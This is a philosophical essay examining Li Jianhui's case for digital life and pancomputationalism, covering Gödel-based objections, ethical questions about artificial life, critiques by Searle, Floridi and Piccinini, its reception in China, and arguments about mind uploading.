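Li's 2002 article on this question is titled 论数字生命的实在论地位 ("On the realist status of digital life"). In his summary of the book, Li claims that the reality of digital life is "indubitable" if we look at it from the perspective of the computer's interior processes, and that the computer contains a virtual world of life with "the same ontological status as our real world".

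The claim about interior processes is true and fits the process view. Steinhart quotes a stronger version by the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan, who argues that computers rearrange real matter and energy, so a structure inside one that satisfies the formal conditions of life is real life made of real stuff. But as Steinhart points out, a word-processing document is just as physical, and nobody thinks it is alive. The interior processes guarantee that there is something in the computer when Tierra runs, but Li still needs his information definition to show that it is an organism.

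His claim about equal status sounds more like the separate-world view. In the summary, he says the creativity of computers has "made us believe" that we can create an independent world, which explains the belief without justifying it. The interior processes don't justify it either, because they happen in our world, inside a physical machine. If "virtual world" is only a name for those processes, it is real but is part of our world, not independent of it. If the term means something more, the processes are no better evidence that such a world exists than the ink in Tolkien's books is evidence that the world he describes exists.

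Li returned to the matter in a 2006 paper, 数字生命的哲学思考 ("Philosophical thinking on digital life"). In the abstract, he calls digital life an important form of virtual reality and asks whether its world is ontologically equivalent to ours.

Philosophers of virtual reality have since divided along similar lines. In *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, Fraser (2024) is dissatisfied with two prominent positions, David Chalmers's "virtual digitalism" and Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman's "virtual fictionalism." In *The Virtual as Personal*, Patrone (2024) says Chalmers holds that virtual entities exist physically within computer systems, which is close to Li's account of interior processes.

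*The Virtual isn't Real* (Champagne, 2024) describes, and then rejects, another argument from Chalmers that might help Li with equal status. It holds that the objects in a perfect and permanent simulation could count as real because our own world could just as well be virtual. The argument would not cover Tierra, which is neither perfect nor permanent. Li's thesis that the universe is itself a computing system would more directly give the digital world and ours equal status, but it is more controversial than the claim it would support.

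### Gödel's theorem

Li also remarks in the summary, without giving an argument, that Gödel's theorem cannot rule out digital life. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, then some truths of arithmetic do not follow from it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used this theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial Life*, Sullins (1997) tries to extend their argument from minds to life.

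Gödel saw that his theorem alone does not rule out a machine mind, but he thought mechanism in biology was a prejudice of the time. He expected mathematicians to prove that physical laws were about as likely to form a human body from randomly scattered particles within geological time as the atmosphere was to separate by chance into its components. This remark led Sullins to look for a connection with artificial life.

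Sullins argues that a program that exists wholly inside a computer can never be more than an extremely good simulation of life. The argument starts from a claim by Steen Rasmussen, an artificial life researcher, that a digital organism needs a reality as real to it as ours is to us, and that the two realities have the same ontological status. The programmer has to supply the physics of the artificial reality as a set of formal axioms. Sullins adopts Gödel's mathematical realism, which holds that numbers exist independently of our minds and that the truths about them are part of reality. No such set of axioms captures all those truths, so the artificial reality always lacks something that ours has, and the two differ in ontological status. The argument doesn't apply to robots, because they act in our reality, and Sullins thinks that people might one day evolve living things from robots that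 can adapt and reproduce.

The objection Sullins heard most often is that Gödel's incompleteness theorem holds in our reality too. He replies that only our mechanised versions of mathematics are incomplete, so our world can contain all of mathematics while an artificial one contains only what its axioms capture. This seems to confuse what a system's rules can prove with what is true of the system. If Tierra's soup holds 375 programs, they can be divided into three equal groups, although no rule in Tierra mentions division. A mathematical realist should expect every truth of arithmetic to hold in the soup, whether or not it can be proved there. Sullins also doesn't name anything an organism does that depends on the unprovable truths, and bacteria live without proving theorems. He presents his case as only the beginnings of an argument, and admits that it also assumes an infinite universe.

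Li is therefore right that the theorem does not rule out digital life. But Li accepts the premise Sullins borrows from Rasmussen, that the two realities have equal status, and Sullins has a better objection to that premise. He says Rasmussen's case for it is circular, because the artificial reality becomes real by having living observers, and the observers can be alive only if their reality is already real. Li could avoid both problems by giving up the separate world and relying on the interior processes alone. Tierra's programs would then be part of our reality, as robots are.

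### Li's ethical questions

In "Artificial life's challenge to philosophy", Li raises several ethical questions and answers one. He writes that destructive programs that can evolve could devastate computers around the world if they spread through networks, so we need ethical and legal rules for them, but he doesn't say what the rules should be. Tierra's programs are fairly safe because they run only on Ray's virtual processors. The case for rules doesn't depend on strong artificial life, since a program can wreck a network without being alive. An evolving program is a worse problem than an ordinary computer virus because its author can't predict what it will become.

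Li asks what we would owe to artificial life with feeling and intelligence, whether we may destroy it, and what it would owe us, but he does not answer these questions. In the abstract of his 2006 paper, he also asks whether we bear ethical and legal responsibility for making digital life, but he does not answer that there.

Li asks what we owe to artificial life that can feel and think. Being alive is clearly not enough to raise the question, since people boil vegetables and disinfect sinks with a clear conscience. There is no reason to think that a program of 80 instructions can feel anything, so it isn't wrong to let the reaper delete it. More sophisticated systems could be different. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that some artificial life may come to deserve moral consideration like that due to other vertebrates or even to humans. They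 don't think a creature's unfamiliar material or human origin should count heavily against it.

Whether we may destroy such a creature depends partly on what would count as destroying it, so Olson's question matters here too. If the creature is pure information, deleting one copy destroys nothing while another exists. If it is a process, switching off the computer stops it, and restarting it from a saved copy might either revive it or replace it with a duplicate. If programmers create separate worlds, they are also responsible for the suffering in them. Olson mentions that novelists would be responsible in the same way, as part of what makes the idea absurd.

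What a creature owes us is separate from what we owe it. A dog can suffer, so we should treat it decently, but it has no duties to us because it can't understand them. Li quotes Doyne Farmer, an early supporter of artificial life, who warned that we may produce cold, hostile beings if we fail as creators, and beings that know far more than we do if we succeed. Beings like that could have duties to us. Li leaves open whether they would owe us more than they owe anyone else because we made them.

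## Is the whole world a computation, and how was the book received?

At the end of his English summary, Li writes that artificial life researchers view the essence of life as computation, and that researchers in other sciences, including artificial intelligence, view the essence of intelligence the same way. He then extends the idea to everything, claiming that "the whole world is constructed by algorithmic rules" and that "in some sense" we can see the universe as a huge computing system. Philosophers call this view pancomputationalism. Li's publication list on Beijing Normal University's staff page includes two papers on the theme, "Towards Computationalism" (2003) and "From the Computational Point of View" (March 2004).

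Others had moved toward this view before Li. In *The Computational Metaphor*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (1998) described a "collective journey toward the belief that the universe is a computer", a trend he first noticed at an early artificial life meeting. He wrote that many people already accepted that thinking is a type of computation and DNA a type of software, and that if they continued in this direction, they would come to see all materials and processes as computation. Kelly was describing a shift in opinion, so Li still needs reasons for each step toward this view.

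### What Li offers for each step

As evidence that life is computation, Li cites DNA computing and computational biology. DNA computing began in 1994, when Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA in a test tube to find a route that visits each of seven points once. The Chinese computer scientist Zhou Changle (2003) describes the method as using genes as a natural resource for calculation. The method shows that people can compute with DNA, as they can with an abacus, but not that DNA is computing in its normal role in a cell.

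The genetic code is better evidence. A cell reads the bases of a gene three at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a protein, much as a program looks up entries in a table. But a cell also pumps ions and burns sugar, and biologists usually explain those processes in terms of concentrations and reaction rates. In "Artificial life's challenge to philosophy", Li asks how computational explanations relate to dynamical ones like these, but leaves the question open. If some of the processes that keep a cell alive have only a dynamical explanation, the first step is at best partly true.

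Li's example for intelligence is artificial intelligence. In "A new paradigm for artificial intelligence", he recalls how Kenneth Appel proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using three computers, 1,200 hours and 20 billion logical decisions. This is good evidence that a computer can do work that requires intelligence in people, but the program could have reached its result quite differently from a mathematician. The same paper presents Brooks's robots as an answer to the troubles of classical artificial intelligence, so Li already doubted that intelligence is mainly symbol manipulation.

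Li names no particular science to support extending computationalism to the whole universe. The most relevant work comes from physics. In *The Computational Universe*, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd (2002) starts from the idea that every physical system registers information and changes it just by evolving in time. For example, a spinning particle can store a bit, and a collision can flip it. Lloyd used the laws of physics to calculate that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began.

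### Describing, simulating and being

Lloyd gives three ways to read this number and calls two of them "relatively uncontroversial". It is an upper limit on how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done. It is also a lower limit on how many steps a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. And if the universe is a computer, it is the number of steps the universe has carried out. Someone can accept the calculation and the first two readings and still think that the universe computes nothing.

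Li's argument runs into the same difficulty, because it is easy to confuse three claims about a thing:

- We can describe it as a computation.
- A computer can simulate it.
- It is a computation.

His 2001 paper on computer simulation experiments gives good examples of the second. Climate scientists, for instance, can't double the carbon dioxide in the air and wait 50 years to see what happens, so they run the experiment on a computer, and nobody concludes from this that the atmosphere is a computer. Li reports that their results ranged from no effect to five degrees of warming.

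A computer may not even be able to simulate everything. The Church-Turing thesis, which people sometimes cite to argue that it could, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a definite procedure. The thesis doesn't cover every physical process. *What Is Computation? And Why Turing?* (2026) describes it as a consensus that scientists gradually reached, not as a theorem or a law of physics.

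The first claim is the weakest, because almost anything satisfies it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle distinguished whether a computer can simulate the brain, which he thought it obviously can, from whether the brain is a computer. He argued that, on the usual definition of computing, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements will match the program.

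We can also interpret a stone that warms from 10 to 11 degrees in the sun as computing a sum, by labelling the first temperature "2 + 3" and the second "5". Robert Stufflebeam therefore argues in *What Makes Something A (Digital) Computer?* that not just any computational interpretation makes a thing a computer.

Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes a stricter test. Suppose that M assigns a computational state to each physical state of a system, and that f is the rule of the computation. If the system goes from physical state s to s′, then

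M(s′) = f(M(s)).

This has to hold for the states the system could have been in as well as those it actually passed through. A pocket calculator meets this condition because it would have shown 6 if someone had entered 2 + 4. The stone doesn't, because nothing about it determines what it would have done with 2 + 4.

Chalmers accepts that every physical system carries out some computation, if only a trivial one with a single state. In that sense the universe computes, but this requires so little that nothing follows about life. The case for digital organisms depends on the third claim as applied to life, which is that being alive consists in carrying out a certain computation, so that anything carrying it out is alive. Pancomputationalism can't establish this, because if everything computes, a dead elephant does too. Li still has to say which computations make a thing alive.

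### Floridi and Piccinini

Li and Xia Yonghong (2018), in *宇宙是一个计算机吗?* ("Is the universe a computer?"), concede that early pancomputationalism relied mainly on Turing's model of computing and drew a lot of criticism. They single out the critics Luciano Floridi and Gualtiero Piccinini.

Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued against the idea that reality is digital in his 2009 paper "Against Digital Ontology". A Turing machine works in separate steps on separate symbols, so if the universe is one, it must be digital. Floridi argues that "digital" and "analogue" apply to the way we describe things at some level of abstraction. An engineer treats water as a smooth fluid and a chemist treats it as countable molecules, but neither has discovered whether water is digital or analogue in itself. He accepts only the weaker view that reality consists of structures that interact.

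A defender could reply that physicists may one day find a smallest unit of space and time. Floridi can answer that this, too, would be a finding at one level of abstraction. But then no discovery in physics could count against his objection, and people who think physics can describe the world as it is in itself will not accept his answer.

In his objection, which doesn't depend on a general view about reality, Piccinini distinguishes between modelling a system with a computer and explaining what it does by saying that it computes. Astronomers can compute a planet's path, but the planet doesn't follow that path by computing it. For Piccinini, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule, whatever those states are physically made of. Unlike a planet's orbit, such a mechanism can go wrong, as when a calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3.

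This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Li's third step, since most of the universe has no function. It is a less serious problem for the first step, because cells have parts with functions and can make errors when copying their DNA. Some processes in organisms may therefore count as computing even on Piccinini's strict account, and one could accept a modest computationalism about heredity while rejecting it about galaxies. On the second step, Piccinini concludes in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that philosophers need a better account of computation before they can settle whether cognition is computation.

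### Natural computation

Li and Xia's reply follows Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, a philosopher of information in Sweden, who broadens the meaning of "computation". A Turing machine takes an input, works on it alone and stops with an answer. Most natural systems work differently. A cell, for example, never finishes and constantly exchanges signals with its surroundings. Dodig-Crnkovic counts such processes as computation, whether digital or continuous, and calls her view info-computationalism. On this view, as Li and Xia present it, the universe is a network of agents that form at different levels of organisation by exchanging information. An agent can be as simple as a molecule and need not have a mind.

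Others had also wanted a wider concept of computation. According to Rapaport's notes, *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computation?"*, Smith thought that an answer to that question would include "a lot more than the theory of Turing machines". Zhou concluded in 2003 that only quantum computing had gone beyond the range of classical computing. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute everything they can, so new hardware does not necessarily provide a new kind of computation. Dodig-Crnkovic's proposal is more radical, because it counts as computing many things that nobody would use to calculate anything.

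The reply largely answers Floridi. It no longer requires the universe to be digital, and a network of interacting agents is close to his own picture of interacting structures. It answers Piccinini much less well. If every exchange of information is computation, and every physical interaction exchanges information, then "the universe computes" means little more than that things in the universe affect one another. Dodig-Crnkovic's approach may still be useful, for example if it leads engineers to new kinds of computer, but that would not make pancomputationalism an important truth about the world.

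The change also weakens the 2004 case for digital organisms. With Turing's concept of computation, if life is a computation, and a universal computer can carry out any computation, then a universal computer can carry out life. With natural computation, the second premise fails. What a bacterium does may count as computation because of its chemistry, and a digital computer that works out the results of that chemistry isn't doing the chemistry. It would only be simulating the bacterium, as Harnad said.

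Li could answer that Turing computation is a special case of natural computation, so Tierra's programs are agents in the network too. That is true, but he would still need his information definition to tell which agents are alive, and the broader theory gives no new support for that definition. He published his English defence of strong artificial life in the same year as the paper with Xia, so he evidently didn't see the change as a reason to give up on digital organisms.

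### Reception in China

The book has no known reviews in Chinese or English. Li's English summary, posted on a blog in August 2006, received one comment, in which a professor of medicine invited readers to look at his own study "on CA in Bio-Medicine" ("CA" presumably stands for cellular automata).

There is no sign of a prize for the book either. *LI Jianhui, Professor* (2024), a profile by his later university, BNBU, reports that two of his books won Beijing awards for philosophy and social science and another won a Ministry of Education award. The profile doesn't name the books, and he had published more than eight by then. Another of his books, *Digital Genesis* (2006), written with Zhang Jiang, is also about artificial life, so citations of it could be mistaken for citations of *Towards Computationalism*.

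Chinese philosophers were arguing about computationalism at the time. In 2003, Liu Xiaoli published "Questioning Computationalism" in the journal that carried Li's "From the Computational Point of View" less than a year later. In *为认知科学的计算主义纲领辩* ("In defence of the computationalist programme of cognitive science"), Ren Xiaoming and Hu Baoshan (2007) treat Liu as a representative critic and report three objections: that people solve real problems with an open-ended stock of background knowledge, most of which symbolic logic cannot supply; that the brain is too complex for existing neural networks to simulate human consciousness fully; and that machines are worse than people at adapting, learning and dealing with their environment.

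Liu's first objection was right about the limits of symbolic logic, but those were not limits of computation. Language models are computer programs, and they now handle a great deal of everyday background knowledge, which they acquired by training on text and not by symbolic inference. Her third objection resembles the complaint about classical artificial intelligence in Li's own paper on Brooks. None of her three objections is about whether life is computation.

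Ren and Hu complain that Chinese work on computationalism leaned towards criticism and neglected its contributions. They also expect artificial life and DNA computing to yield new methods. Li's book, published three years earlier, would have suited their purpose as a Chinese work on artificial life that favoured computationalism, but they do not cite Li. One omission proves little, particularly as their main subject is the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, but it gives no reason to think that the book had become a standard work.

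Later Chinese writers have taken up parts of the theme. Li Quanmin and Gao Jun (2024), in *计算哲学的反思与展望* ("Reflections and prospects on computational philosophy"), recommend using computation to study philosophical problems and see it as a new stage of analytic philosophy. A philosopher can build computational models without believing that the world is a computer, just as a biologist can use Tierra without believing that it is alive.

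Gao Siyang and Hao Yanjun (2024) are more hostile in *算法主义的哲学反思* ("Philosophical criticism of algorithmism"). They regard "algorithmism" as a modern form of rationalism and think it has no satisfactory answer to Gödel's theorem or to the problem of consciousness. Li dismisses the objection from Gödel, but only as an objection to digital life. A theory of life doesn't have to explain consciousness, but his second step, about intelligence, is more open to the objection from consciousness if intelligence includes being conscious.

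The idea that everything is computation also has a popular audience in China. Wolfram's essay collection *Adventures of a Computational Explorer* has the Chinese title 万物皆计算, "Everything Is Computation". In a preface, Wan Weigang (2025) praises Wolfram's project, begun in 2020, to derive all the laws of physics from very simple rules. If the project succeeded, Li's remark about algorithmic rules would have far better support than it had in 2004, though one could still ask whether the world actually executes those rules or can merely be described by them.

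### Li's later work

Computationalism appears in Li's books before and after 2004. According to PhilPeople, it is one of the topics of a 2002 essay collection, and a chapter of his 2006 textbook reveals the computationalist worldview within artificial life. In 2012 he published *Computationalism: A New View of World*. Fu Zheng and Li (2013) were hopeful about the future of the computational theory of mind, which they traced to Pythagoras and Plato, who discussed the mathematical nature of the soul.

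Li is more guarded in his next titles, *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties* (2016), *Formalization of Mind and Its Challenges* (2017) and *Transcranial Theory of Cognition* (2018). "Transcranial" means that cognition reaches beyond the skull. In a 2019 paper on the same theory, Li describes what many scientists and philosophers see as a revolution in cognitive science. They hold that cognition depends on the body and its surroundings and may extend into tools such as notebooks, whereas the traditional theory is that the mind computes with internal representations.

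Chinese psychologists had made a similar case a decade earlier. Li Qiwei (2008), in *"认知科学"与"第二代认知科学"刍议* ("Cognitive revolution and second-generation cognitive science"), argued that neither the computational metaphor nor neural network models could overcome the flaw of treating the mind as disembodied.

Li Jianhui's book on transcranial cognition and his defence of pancomputationalism with Xia both appeared in 2018, so the dates don't fit a loss of faith in computationalism, though his titles might suggest one. The two works are compatible if computation means natural computation, because a brain, a body and a notebook can exchange information without any of them running a program, but they are much harder to reconcile if it means what a Turing machine does. Li therefore seems to have given up the older, Turing-machine concept of computation, at least for minds and the universe.

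A related 2025 paper on his PhilPeople page, "Mind uploading and its metaphysical foundations", compares two ways people hope to escape death. Brain simulation would copy the organisation of a brain into a computer, while brain replacement would swap the brain's parts for artificial ones. According to the paper, simulation presupposes role functionalism about mental states, and replacement presupposes realizer functionalism.

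Role functionalists hold that being in pain means having some state that plays pain's role in a creature. Realizer functionalists hold that pain is the particular physical state that plays this role, which may differ between people and machines. Li's information definition of life resembles role functionalism. A realizer version would identify life on Earth with certain chemical processes. Whatever played their role in a computer would be physically different, even if we also called it life. But the paper is about minds, and Li doesn't have to treat life the same way.

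### Wang on mortal computation

Wang Huaping (2026) goes further in *从可朽计算看心灵上传* ("Mind uploading from the perspective of mortal computation"). Ordinary software is "immortal" because a saved copy can run on another machine after the first breaks. A mortal computation depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends with it. According to Wang, it has three features: it constantly uses energy, it has adapted to the peculiarities of its hardware in ways that can't be transferred, and it decays.

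He finds the same features in consciousness. The brain's energy use drops sharply under deep anaesthesia, an experience always belongs to a particular subject, and consciousness fades in sleep, illness and death. If consciousness is a mortal computation, people who want to upload themselves face a dilemma. An upload without consciousness would be pointless, and a conscious upload would have its own consciousness, so the original person would not have survived.

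Wang's argument is weakest where he concludes that two things are the same because they have similar features. Every experience belongs to somebody, but that doesn't mean the hardware that produces it can't be reproduced. Wang also has to explain why we survive the normal replacement of material in our brains but would not survive the gradual replacement of neurons by chips. He answers that a living brain maintains itself through normal replacement, while engineers impose the chips from outside. This difference is real, but he doesn't say how much replacement would be too much, or why a chip that took part in the brain's self-maintenance would still break the continuity.

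Wang's argument is about consciousness, not life. If it were extended to life, Tierra's programs would clearly not count as alive, because anyone can save them to a disk and run them on another computer. But one can also accept his conclusion and keep Li's definition of life. A digital organism could then be alive without being conscious, as most people think a bacterium is.
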